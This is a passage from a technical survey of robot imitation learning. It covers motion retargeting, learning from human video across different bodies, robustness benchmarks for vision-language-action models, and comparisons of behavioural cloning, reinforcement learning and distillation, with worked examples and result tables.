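*Motion retargeting* converts the movements of one body into movements for another. Engineers choose points on the person's body, such as the wrist and elbow, and pair them with points on the robot. At each moment, software looks for the robot's joint angles $q$ that minimise a sum such as

$$\sum_k w_k\,\|p_k(q)-h_k\|^2,$$

where $h_k$ is the position of a point on the person, $p_k(q)$ is the position of its partner on the robot, and $w_k$ is the importance of that pair.

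Suppose a person reaches for a cup with her elbow at a right angle. Her upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, so her hand is 42 cm from her shoulder. The robot's two arm segments are each 25 cm long. If it copies her elbow angle, its hand stops 7 cm short of the cup. To reach the cup, it has to open its elbow to 116 degrees. So the engineer has to decide whether the robot should copy the angle of her elbow or the position of her hand. Neither choice works for a cup 60 cm away, which she can reach with her arm straight, because the robot's arm extends only 50 cm.

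This approach has long been used on robots with roughly human bodies. According to *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019), researchers first attached sensors to people to teach humanoid robots to reach, walk and gesture. Later work used visual markers to capture movements as demanding as acrobatics and martial arts. The equipment is often expensive and can't be used on existing videos. Such methods also need accurate estimates of the person's pose and a hand-designed mapping between the person's body and the robot's, according to *EXE* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

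### Filling in the missing actions

A video shows what happened but contains no record of the motor commands or muscle forces that caused it. Behavioural cloning needs actions, so the learner has to work them out. It can do this with an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and estimates the action that leads from one to the other. Torabi and colleagues used such a model in a method from 2018 called behavioural cloning from observation:

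1. The learner tries out actions with its own body. It records the state before each action, the action, and the state after it.
2. It fits the inverse dynamics model to these records by supervised learning.
3. It applies the model to each pair of successive states in the demonstrations, and so obtains an action for every step.
4. It clones the completed demonstrations in the ordinary way.

The actions in step 3 are ones that the *learner* would need, which helps when the bodies differ. Suppose the driver presses her car's brake pedal halfway, and the learner is the loaded van that needs twice the distance to stop. A plain clone would also press the pedal halfway, and the van would lose speed only half as fast as her car did. An inverse model fitted to the van's own driving would output a full press, because that slows the van at her car's rate.

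If she had pressed her own pedal fully, though, nothing the van could do would match. The model would still return an action, with no indication that it was wrong. A feasibility test like Price and Boutilier's could detect this. So the method can correct for actions that have different effects, but not for actions that have no equivalent.

Torabi and colleagues note that many such methods also assume that one action is enough to get from each recorded state to the next. This assumption fails at almost every step when a slow robot copies a quick person. In 2018, Pathak and colleagues relaxed the assumption by letting the learner take several actions to get close enough to each recorded frame before aiming for the next.

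Adversarial imitation can also do without recorded actions if the classifier compares only the states that the learner and the demonstrator visit. But two agents that move round a ring at the same speed in opposite directions visit the same places equally often, so the classifier can't distinguish them. Giving it pairs of successive states solves this problem, because the order of the states in each pair reveals the direction of movement. For agents with different sets of actions, Zolna and colleagues used pairs of states separated by random lengths of time, which improved imitation.

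Another option is to learn a code for each change before knowing which action causes it. In 2019, Edwards and colleagues trained a model on state-only demonstrations to sort the changes into *latent actions*, labels with no physical meaning at first. A limited amount of practice then linked each label to the real action that produced that kind of change. The approach can use large amounts of video, but the code can include anything that changes between frames. Cai and colleagues criticise later versions for mixing movement with irrelevant details such as the background and lighting.

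### A reward learned from several bodies

Some tasks require different bodies to use entirely different methods. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person would probably scoop up all five at once, whereas a robot with two fingers might have to move them one at a time. Their poses and steps differ, but both make progress towards the same goal, and XIRL turns that progress into a reward.

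Its first part is an encoder $\phi$, a neural network that converts each image into a list of numbers. Training uses videos of several bodies doing the same task, with no actions and no labels for which frames correspond. It repeats the following steps:

1. Choose frame $t$ from one video and compute its code.
2. Find the closest match in a second video. This is an average of that video's codes, with a weight of $e^{-d^2}$ for a frame at distance $d$, so nearby frames count most.
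3. Look for the closest match to that average back in the first video, and compute the expected frame number $\mu$.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce $(\mu-t)^2$.

This test rules out useless codes. Suppose the code recorded only the size of the body, and the first video had 99 frames. All of its frames would have the same code, so the search would return to frame 50 on average, wherever it began. Starting from frame 10, the loss would be $40^2=1{,}600$. With a code that records progress through the task, the search returns close to frame 10 even if the second body took three times as long, so the videos don't need to be aligned in time.

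The reward for being in state $s$ is then

$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the average code of the last frames of all the videos, and $\kappa$ is the average distance between the codes of the first frames and $g$. If $\kappa$ is 2, a typical starting position earns −2 per step, a position half as far from $g$ earns −0.5, and the goal earns 0. A new body can practise with this reward straight away, because it needs only a picture of the scene.

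Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a marked zone. The agent was a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. Each body supplied 1,000 demonstrations. The gripper's demonstrations took 2.3 times as long on average as the long stick's, because the long stick can push all the debris at once. The learned reward worked for bodies that weren't in its training videos. In some cases, the new body learned faster with it than with the true reward, which only measured the fraction of debris in the zone at the end. In another test, a simulated robot arm learned using a reward derived from videos of people pushing an object, and it needed less practice than with the best existing methods.

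XIRL assumes that every video ends in success and that the ending is what every demonstrator wanted. If people always put the broom away after sweeping, putting it away would become part of the goal. Although XIRL's full name includes "inverse reinforcement learning", the method doesn't look for a reward that would make the demonstrator's choices good ones. Torabi and colleagues classify similar methods as "reward engineering" because the reward is a designer's estimate and not necessarily the one behind the demonstrations. As is usual with reward learning, every new body also has to practise before it can do the task.

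### One policy for many bodies

*Cross Domain Robot Imitation with Invariant Representation* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2021) encodes actions as well as states. The simulated robots in each family differ in measurements such as thigh length. A long pendulum and a short one should respond differently to the same tilt, so comparing raw states and actions across robots is misleading. The encoders receive the robot's measurements along with its state or action. Training penalises any information about the measurements that remains in the codes, and requires a single model to predict the next code for every robot in the family. A new robot learns by adversarial imitation on these codes. The method worked on robots it had not seen, but it can't handle robots with different numbers of joints.

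Large models made this careful alignment seem less necessary. Open X-Embodiment, which began in 2023, pooled recordings from many laboratories. Developers could then use behaviour cloning to train a single policy for many kinds of robot, with one network and one format for observations and actions. The resulting policies showed that skills can transfer between robots, often with no alignment beyond the shared format.

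The next step was to treat people as one more kind of robot. Head-mounted cameras and headsets can now record hand positions in three dimensions along with video, so the learner no longer has to guess every action. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of first-person video, with the position of every finger joint, as people did 194 tabletop tasks such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry.

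Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this idea at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They continued training π0.5, a VLA that had already trained on many robots. Half of the new training data was video of people doing a new task, and the other half was robot data for the closest task the robots had done before. They used the same training objectives for both, and treated the position and angle of the person's palm as those of the robot's gripper.

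| Task | New in the human video | Human video | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | an unfamiliar home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | an unfamiliar home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | unfamiliar objects | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | sorting by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the others measure how many objects or eggs went to the right place. The robot trained without human video put eggs into the cartons at random, so it scored 57% without knowing how to sort them. Training on human video closed about half of the gap between 57% and a perfect score.

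Human video helped only when the model's earlier robot training was varied enough. Kareer and colleagues found this by repeating the experiment with models whose earlier training had covered fewer tasks, places and robots. In a model with no earlier robot training, the internal representations of human and robot data were completely separate. They overlapped more as the training became more varied, and performance on the new tasks rose with the overlap. This correlation is consistent with the idea that varied training produces representations that don't depend on the body, but doesn't prove it.

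All four tests required the robot to do something new, but with almost no new movements. It could already pick up eggs and put them down, for example. It learned to grip only from robot data, because the human recordings didn't include gripper actions. It is hard to tell from video how far a hand has opened. The people also made their recordings with the robot in mind, repeating each task and keeping their hands in view. As Christiano observed, researchers tend to demonstrate tasks in ways their systems can imitate.

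### Redrawing the person as a robot

Some researchers have removed robot data altogether. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HumanEgo*, trained policies on 30 minutes of human video per task and nothing else. They edited the recordings so that the person seemed to have a robot's hand:

1. A person does the task while wearing camera glasses, and software tracks her hands and the objects.
2. The software paints her arm out of every image and draws in a virtual gripper, along with marked points on the objects.
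3. It treats her thumb and index finger as the gripper's two jaws. The midpoint between the fingertips gives the gripper's position, and the distance between them determines whether it is open or closed.
4. It expresses the pose of each hand relative to each object.

Step 4 makes part of the description independent of where the camera is. Write the pose of an object as a matrix $T_O$ and the pose of the hand as $T_H$, both as seen from the camera. The hand's pose relative to the object is $T_O^{-1}T_H$. Moving the camera multiplies both matrices by the same matrix $G$, which cancels out:

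$$(GT_O)^{-1}(GT_H)=T_O^{-1}G^{-1}G\,T_H=T_O^{-1}T_H.$$

The policy learns to output gripper poses through behavioural cloning. On the robot, different software produces the same kinds of input, and a standard controller moves the arm to those poses.

The robot attempted four tasks: putting a croissant on a plate, unstacking and restacking cups, watering flowers with two arms, and turning a crank. Across 40 attempts at each task, it succeeded 92.5% of the time on average. With 15 minutes of video per task, it succeeded 75% of the time. The same trained policies also ran on two other makes of arm.

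A second set of policies learned from 30 minutes of *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot itself. These succeeded 51.2% of the time, though they also used a different network. When Wang and colleagues trained their own network on teleoperation for the croissant task, it reached 65%, against 95% with human video. A human demonstration took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so half an hour yields roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones. The human demonstrations were also smoother and more varied. The results therefore do not show that a person's movements are better examples for a robot than the robot's own.

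Wang and colleagues also re-implemented five earlier methods that learn from human video alone and gave each the same 30 minutes. Their averages ranged from 1.9% to 45.0%. The lowest scores came from EgoZero (2025) and another method that describes the scene as points in space, without relating the hand to particular objects. Their grippers tended to arrive slightly to one side of the object and never recovered. Because a competing team built these versions, the scores may understate what EgoZero can do.

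The painting and drawing turned out to be the less important part. These are the success rates for watering flowers with different inputs:

| Input to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Human video, unedited | 7.5% |
| Human video with the arm painted out and points drawn in | 20% |
| The robot's own camera images | 32.5% |
| Relative poses, no separate image | 75% |
| Unedited human video and relative poses | 85% |
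| Edited video and relative poses | 95% |

Even images from the robot's own camera, which have no visual mismatch, gave a success rate of only 32.5%. Most of the success came from describing the task in terms of the geometry between the hand and the object.

### Sharing only part of the action

HumanEgo works because a thumb and finger resemble a two-jaw gripper. For other hands, Cai and colleagues split the action into two parts. Wrist position goes into a part shared across bodies, because reaching for a cup takes the wrist to much the same place whatever hand is attached. Rotation, fingers and grip go into a separate part for each body.

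The EXE system turns the shared part into one of 64 codes at each moment, using the same codes for people and robots. A vision-language model then learns to predict these codes from images and instructions. On human video it predicts only the shared codes, and on robot data it also predicts the robot's private ones. A separate network learns from robot demonstrations to produce the robot's real movements.

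Position alone can be misleading because a person may grasp a cup from above while a gripper takes it from the side, so their wrists follow different paths to the same result. EXE therefore also uses a language model to compare the written instructions, and training gives similar codes to movements with similar instructions. The language model thus helps determine which movements count as equivalent, but adding this step raised success by only 0.3 percentage points.

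On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, EXE succeeded 76.2% of the time. Cai and colleagues report a success rate for the baseline without this pretraining of 66.8% in their main comparison but 73.2% in a later one, so the gain could be about nine points or three. Human video may not account for all of that gain, because the pretraining also gave EXE extra training on the same robot data that the baseline learned from. On a simulated humanoid with fingers, success rose from 52.0% to 56.6%. On a real robot sweeping up rubbish, it rose from six attempts in ten to eight, and from one in ten to three with unfamiliar objects in the scene. This one task needed 2,450 robot demonstrations.

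*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes movement in words. Software converts each second of hand or gripper motion into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm, tilt left 10 degrees, close gripper". The model learns to predict these phrases from human and robot recordings, while a second network learns the exact movements. On 14 simulated tasks that the model had never trained on, adding human data raised success from 7.2% to 16.4%. Another AI model wrote short explanations of why each movement suited the scene, and training on these as well raised success to 38.3%. With the explanations but no human data, success was 18.4%.

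In tests on a real two-armed robot, EgoLAP completed an average of 80.1% of its task steps, although its training had included no robot with quite the same arrangement of arms and cameras. Two versions that replaced the phrases with standard numerical codes completed 26%, though one of them scored that low only because the explanations made it worse. This result is consistent with the idea that a language model already groups movements by purpose and can use the phrases to connect a person's movements with a robot's.

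Much more of the training data now comes from people rather than robots. *EgoScale* (2026) describes training in two stages. The first uses 20,854 hours of first-person human video covering over 6,000 tasks. The second adds about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data, recorded with matching cameras on 344 tabletop tasks. Wrist motion is the part of the action shared across bodies, and small networks specific to each body handle the hands.

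These systems all treat some movements of a person and a robot as the same, but they draw the line in different places:

| System | What counts as the same | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| EXE | wrist position | 2,450 demonstrations for the real task |
| Kareer and colleagues | wrist position and angle | varied earlier training, plus half of the final mixture |
| *EgoScale* | wrist motion | 4 hours in the second stage |
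| EgoLAP | position, angle and open or closed, in words | recordings from other robot set-ups |
| HumanEgo | position, angle and open or closed, relative to objects | none |

### A new robot still needs its own examples

Transfer between robots can also be difficult, even when they come from the same maker. In *Ego-CEVR*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested it with two AgiBot robots, the G2 and the G1. Their model uses video to learn how a scene changes during a task, and robot demonstrations to learn how to act. They gave it 50 demonstrations of the G2 pouring water and five of the G1 doing the same. It then succeeded 60% of the time on the G2 and 5% on the G1.

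When the G1 was trained to pour, video from its head camera helped more than video of people, and additional demonstrations with recorded actions helped most. Adding human videos of pouring raised the success rate to 15%, while adding the G1's videos, which had no recorded actions, raised it to 35%. Using 50 demonstrations on the G1 instead of five raised it to 60%.

Human video helped more when the robot already had enough demonstrations of its own. In a separate test with 50 robot demonstrations, ten hours of human video raised the success rate from 60% to 75% at pouring and from 60% to 80% at sorting packages. Ten hours of robot video raised it to 95% at pouring and 85% at sorting.

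Together with the results from Physical Intelligence, this suggests that human video can show a robot which objects matter and what should happen to them, but that the robot still learns how to use its own body mainly from robot data. The exception is when engineers build the conversion from human motion to robot motion themselves, as in HumanEgo.

### What counts as the same movement

For many everyday tasks, these systems let a robot copy a demonstrator whose body differs from its own. If a task only requires something to move along roughly the right path and close at the right moment, a robot without fingers can learn it from a person without inferring what the person wanted. Apart from XIRL and the adversarial methods, the systems described here still clone actions, but the actions are first re-described in terms that apply to both bodies.

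The new description partly replaces a reward. The block-stacking robot couldn't usefully imitate a person who stacked quickly. If the recordings showed only where each block went, without any timing, a slow stack would match a fast one exactly and an ordinary clone would succeed. But whoever left out the timing has decided that speed doesn't matter, just as a designer does by choosing a reward that ignores speed.

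Re-describing the action helps less when the learner can do things the demonstrator can't. An imitator on the cargo bike would still follow the car's route, even if the car's steering were translated perfectly into handlebar movements. A reward like XIRL's measures only progress on the task, so each body can find its own method. None of these experiments compares the two approaches on the same task, so it is unclear how much of an advantage this is, given the practice it requires.

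The translation also fails outright when it omits something the task depends on.

*Contact forces* are the clearest case of information that video can miss. Videos of someone holding an egg and someone crushing one may show the same wrist path until the shell breaks. HumanEgo and EgoLAP record a grip only as open or closed. Researchers have begun to work on this problem. *Ego2Real* (2026) concerns learning from first-person recordings that include touch, and *Ego2Contact* (2026) concerns predicting touch from ordinary video. But even a perfect record of force would need adjusting for the robot's gripper. To hold a 300-gram cup between two fingertips with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a person has to press with about 2.5 newtons on each side. A gripper with smoother pads and a coefficient of 0.3 needs 4.9 newtons, so it would drop the cup if it copied the person's force.

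A robot's *missing fingers* cause a different kind of error. When a person unscrews a small cap by rolling it between her fingertips, her wrist hardly moves, so EXE's shared part would show almost no movement. HumanEgo assumes that an object stays fixed relative to the hand once grasped, so it would record a closed gripper holding a cap that never turns. Wang and colleagues say their system can't represent turning an object in the hand, slipping or re-grasping, and its precision levels off at about 1 cm. A gripper could unscrew the cap by turning its whole wrist, but no recording of her would contain that movement.

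*Differences in speed* can make a copied movement fail in fast tasks, though they are harmless in slow ones. If a person moves a pan upwards at 2 metres per second, the pancake rises about 20 cm. A robot that moves the pan along the same path at half the speed sends the pancake up only 5 cm, because the height depends on the square of the speed. If the description includes only the path of the pan, the robot has followed it perfectly even though the pancake doesn't turn over. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that their one-second phrases, rounded to the nearest centimetre, may miss what matters in fast tasks with a lot of contact.

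## Do large models trained by copying still fail in new situations?

The usual argument against copying relies on the assumption that demonstrations leave out most situations. If demonstrations covered enough different kitchens, cups and tables, almost any new situation would resemble something in the data, and a model trained by copying could handle it without a reward.

### New places matter more than repetition

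*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested this with over 40,000 demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held gripper. In one task, the robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In another, it had to place a computer mouse on its pad, facing forwards. The researchers trained a separate policy to copy the demonstrations for each task, and varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations in the training data. They tested the policies only in places, or with objects, that the training data did not include.

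Testers scored each trial from 0 to 1. If $X$ is the number of training places, each with its own object, the shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law:

$$1-\text{score}\approx\beta X^{-\alpha}.$$

For the mouse task, a policy trained in 32 places scored about 0.93. According to the fitted curve, a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, or 37 times as many, to cut the shortfall from 1 to about a seventh of its size. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many places. The researchers left this prediction for others to check.

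Repeating demonstrations in the same places helped much less. Scores stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 places. Recording demonstrations with several objects in each place also stopped helping once there were about 16 places.

Four people then spent an afternoon recording two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. In eight new places with new objects, the clones succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time. So a clone can do well outside its training data, at least when the new places differ from the old ones in the same ways the old ones differ from each other.

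This ability came partly from the clones' visual network, which had already been trained on a large collection of images. With that network, the policy for pouring water scored 0.90, compared with 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch on the demonstrations. Each policy did only one task, so these experiments can't show whether a clone would cope with a new goal.

### High scores that depend on familiar scenes

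The most common test for the vision-language-action models (VLAs) described earlier is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Many models now succeed in over 90% of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for differences in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice. A model can therefore get a high score by repeating the movements it copied.

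They built a harder version that changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, while keeping every task possible. They tested OpenVLA, an early open VLA, along with π0 and its successor π0.5. Success fell to nearly zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two models scored zero.

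The individual failures suggest why. When told to put the salad dressing in a basket, a model picked up a tin of soup that stood in the dressing's usual place. When the dressing was removed, the model closed its gripper on empty air. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed its movements. Models could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

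Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time for ten models. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
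| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 76.5 |

Some of these changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera could move to twice its original distance or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene. The results in the last column look milder than those from LIBERO-PRO partly because the column combines two changes. For several models, adding irrelevant objects did little harm, while moving the target object did a lot.

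The results for reworded instructions are misleadingly good because of the shortcut learning described earlier. A model can succeed on some tasks without using the instruction. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot usually still reached for the soup.

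Combined changes consistently lowered success more than their separate effects would predict. If one change leaves 80% of a model's successes and another leaves 60%, we would expect 48% to remain under both. Changes often occur together in the real world too, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that this makes it hard to identify what the robot needs to adapt.

### How far does varied training help?

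Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations. The success rate across all 10,030 altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With the camera moved, it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with the arm in a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The researchers generated the training variations with the same software they used for the tests, so the model was already familiar with this kind of camera change.

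*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this robustness extends to other changes. It kept every task the same and changed only the robot's set-up, such as the camera mounting, the strength of each movement or the wear on the gripper's pads. The average success rate of eight VLAs fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle of five severity levels, and to 50.9% at the highest.

The model with varied training did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the main camera changed. With the camera in a new position, it succeeded 78.7% of the time, against 59.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. On every fault that left the camera images unchanged, the two models scored within about a percentage point, so the varied demonstrations helped only with the kinds of change they included.

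One of these faults changed the effects of the robot's actions, as in the example of the loaded van. The researchers rotated the directions in which the arm carried out its commands, as poor calibration might. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96.6% to an average of 67.3%, but that of another clone, X-VLA, fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, whereas many policies output how far it should move. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in relative movements can add up. In this case, a better description of the action gave a clone some of the robustness that people hope to get from a reward.

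Newer models do better on average, but their performance still depends heavily on what changes. ABot-M0, a model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. The new model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded 67.3% of the time when the layout changed, but its success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8% when the camera moved.

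These results show that broad earlier training doesn't protect a policy from the effects of narrow later training. π0.5 had learned from many robots and places before its final training on LIBERO, and it still often followed the old task when given a new one. The results don't show that copying can never handle such changes, because the LIBERO demonstrations link each scene closely to particular movements and are the last thing most of these models train on.

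### Improving a clone through practice

A clone can also keep learning after it has copied. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence did this with a successor to π0.5. Their method, RECAP, starts from a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and repeats these steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. Each attempt gets a label for success or failure, and a person can take over to correct a mistake, in a form of DAgger.
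2. A second network learns from all the attempts so far to estimate how many steps remain until success.
3. For each action, software compares these estimates before and after, and marks the action as good if it brought success closer than expected.
4. The policy trains by supervised learning on all the data, including the failures, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the software sets the mark to "good".

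Suppose the network estimates that 400 steps remain, and ten steps later it estimates 350. The robot has made 50 steps of progress in ten, so it is 40 steps ahead of expectation. This is the *advantage* of what it did. If it had dropped the object and the estimate had risen to 450, the advantage would have been −60. Plain cloning would copy both movements equally, while RECAP trains the robot to produce both but can then prompt it for the better kind.

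As *ExToken* (2026) explains, this lets the method use imperfect attempts as well as demonstrations, without the policy-gradient updates common in reinforcement learning. (Those updates need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for policies that build their actions from random noise.)

On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, assembled boxes for use in a factory, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Amin and colleagues argue that practice lets a robot fix its own mistakes and become faster than a person steering it.

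The improvement came from a combination of success labels, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, so the reward alone can't explain the headline results. Most of those results are also for tasks the robot had practised. The test in a new home is some evidence of generalisation, but it doesn't show what the robot would do if the goal changed.

Practice with a reward doesn't necessarily make a policy more robust. RIPT-VLA had further training by reinforcement learning, but under every change in the LIBERO-Plus table above, it scores nearly the same as OpenVLA-OFT, which learned only from demonstrations. If a learner practises only in familiar scenes, relying on those scenes still earns the reward.

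### A robot policy trained without demonstrations

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, used rewards to train a model to control robots, without copying robot demonstrations. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that accepts images and text and reasons in words before answering. At each turn, the model received camera images, reasoned about what to do, and gave the next position for the robot's hand. A separate controller then moved the arm. The reward was 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 otherwise.

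The learner made a group of attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Training raised the probability of everything the model wrote in a successful attempt and lowered it for a failed one, using the score

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. The original model succeeded in about 2% of attempts on the three easier groups of LIBERO tasks and 0.4% on the longest ones, so Tang and colleagues trained it on the easier groups first. Its success rate on the long tasks rose to 39.0% before it had practised any of them.

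This table compares the final LIBERO-trained model with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks:

| Test | π0.5, cloned | Tang and colleagues, practice only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| Familiar scene, new task | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Familiar task, objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |

The clone was better whenever the movement it had copied was still correct. On LIBERO-Plus, where most changes affect only what the robot sees, both models lost about the same number of points. But when the robot had to do something different, the clone nearly always failed, while the other model lost only about 17 points.

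This is weaker evidence for learning from a reward than it looks, because the two models differ in several other ways. They started from different pretrained models, and only one reasoned in words. When Tang and colleagues made their model think less before each move, its success on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they did not train on LIBERO, reached 80.6% when allowed to reason for as long as possible. Tang and colleagues also took π0.5's scores from other researchers' work instead of testing it themselves.

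Policies trained on broad recordings, without the narrow final training, can handle some new tasks. RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks that were new to all the models compared on it. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which learned from a large collection of real robot recordings, succeeded in 36.8% of attempts, and a version of π0.5 trained on the same collection succeeded in 28.0%. The best of these policies was about as good here as Tang and colleagues' model, which succeeded in 37.3% of attempts after further practice on two tasks in another simulator.

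The clearest evidence of what practice added comes from comparing Tang and colleagues' model with the model it started from. After practice, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never used, while the original model succeeded in none. Testing whether copying could have done the same would require training Qwen3.8-27B on demonstrations of the same tasks, including the reasoning.

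### Copying text and practising on it

Language model researchers have the same dispute, but their experiments are easier because the learner can practise without a robot. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) means training an existing model on example answers, usually written by people or by a stronger model. It is behavioural cloning on text. The state is all the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is the log loss introduced at the beginning. The dynamics are trivial because each action is simply added to the end of the text.

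Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, first used SFT on a language model with 11 billion parameters that can also read images. They then compared one copy trained with more SFT to another trained with reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of computation for each. The RL copy wrote its own answers. A program checked each answer, gave it a reward and provided feedback on what was wrong, so that the model could try again.

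One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions explained the new rule. With a king, a 6 and two 4s, a correct answer under the training rule is $10+6+4+4=24$. Under the new rule, that sum gives 27, but $(13-6)\times4-4$ gives 24. A model that has learned to do arithmetic can find the second answer, while one that has memorised what to write when it sees a king will fail.

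The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model gave compass directions in training, and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "left" or "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance, by swapping black cards for red ones or moving from New York to other cities. These are the scores under the new conditions:

| What changed | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
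|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Type of direction, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Type of direction, streets shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows about types of direction give the share of correct moves, and the card rows give the share of solved hands.

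RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the size of the effect varied a lot. RL added only about three points when the card values changed, and the model still failed on 85% of hands. SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% may mostly reflect a failure to follow the instructions about how to answer. A model that keeps answering "north" when the allowed answer is "left" gets no credit, even if it has the route right.

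The gain from RL also depended on repeated attempts. On the text version of the card game, RL improved the score under the new rule by 0.5 points when the model had one attempt per hand and 6 points when it had ten attempts with feedback. SFT demonstrations don't give the model practice at using feedback on its own mistakes.

RL could not replace copying either. Without any SFT, the original model produced such long and disorganised answers that the program couldn't find anything to reward, and every RL run failed. RL also failed to recover performance under the new rule when it started from a model with too much SFT. As with the eight failed robot attempts, a learner has to succeed sometimes before rewards can make the successful behaviour more frequent.

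Later work disputes that copying caused the poor results. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the rule never changed during training, so the model could match the demonstrations without reading it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that varying the instructions during SFT helped models follow new ones, and that demonstrations with written-out reasoning helped them solve harder problems. These changes closed much of the gap with RL without adding a reward. They resemble the extra viewpoints that stopped robots from identifying the task by camera angle.

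### Is the reward responsible?

RL differs from SFT in several ways, any of which could explain its better results. It uses a reward, it trains on text that the model generated itself, and it may preserve more of the model's original knowledge.

*On-policy distillation* separates the first two. The learner writes an answer, and a stronger model, the *teacher*, gives probabilities for the next word at every point in that answer. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method resembles DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the human demonstrator. The learner still gets help with its own mistakes, without anyone having to define success.

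Suppose the learner has written "13 + 6 + 4 + 4 =" and is about to write "24", which was correct under the old rule. The teacher gives almost all its probability to "27", so training corrects the learner at this point. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers would rarely include this line, because the teacher would seldom have started such a sum. If on-policy distillation did as well as RL from the same starting model, training on the learner's own outputs would explain RL's advantage over SFT, and the reward would be unnecessary. The learner could still be limited by its teacher, though, as any copier could.

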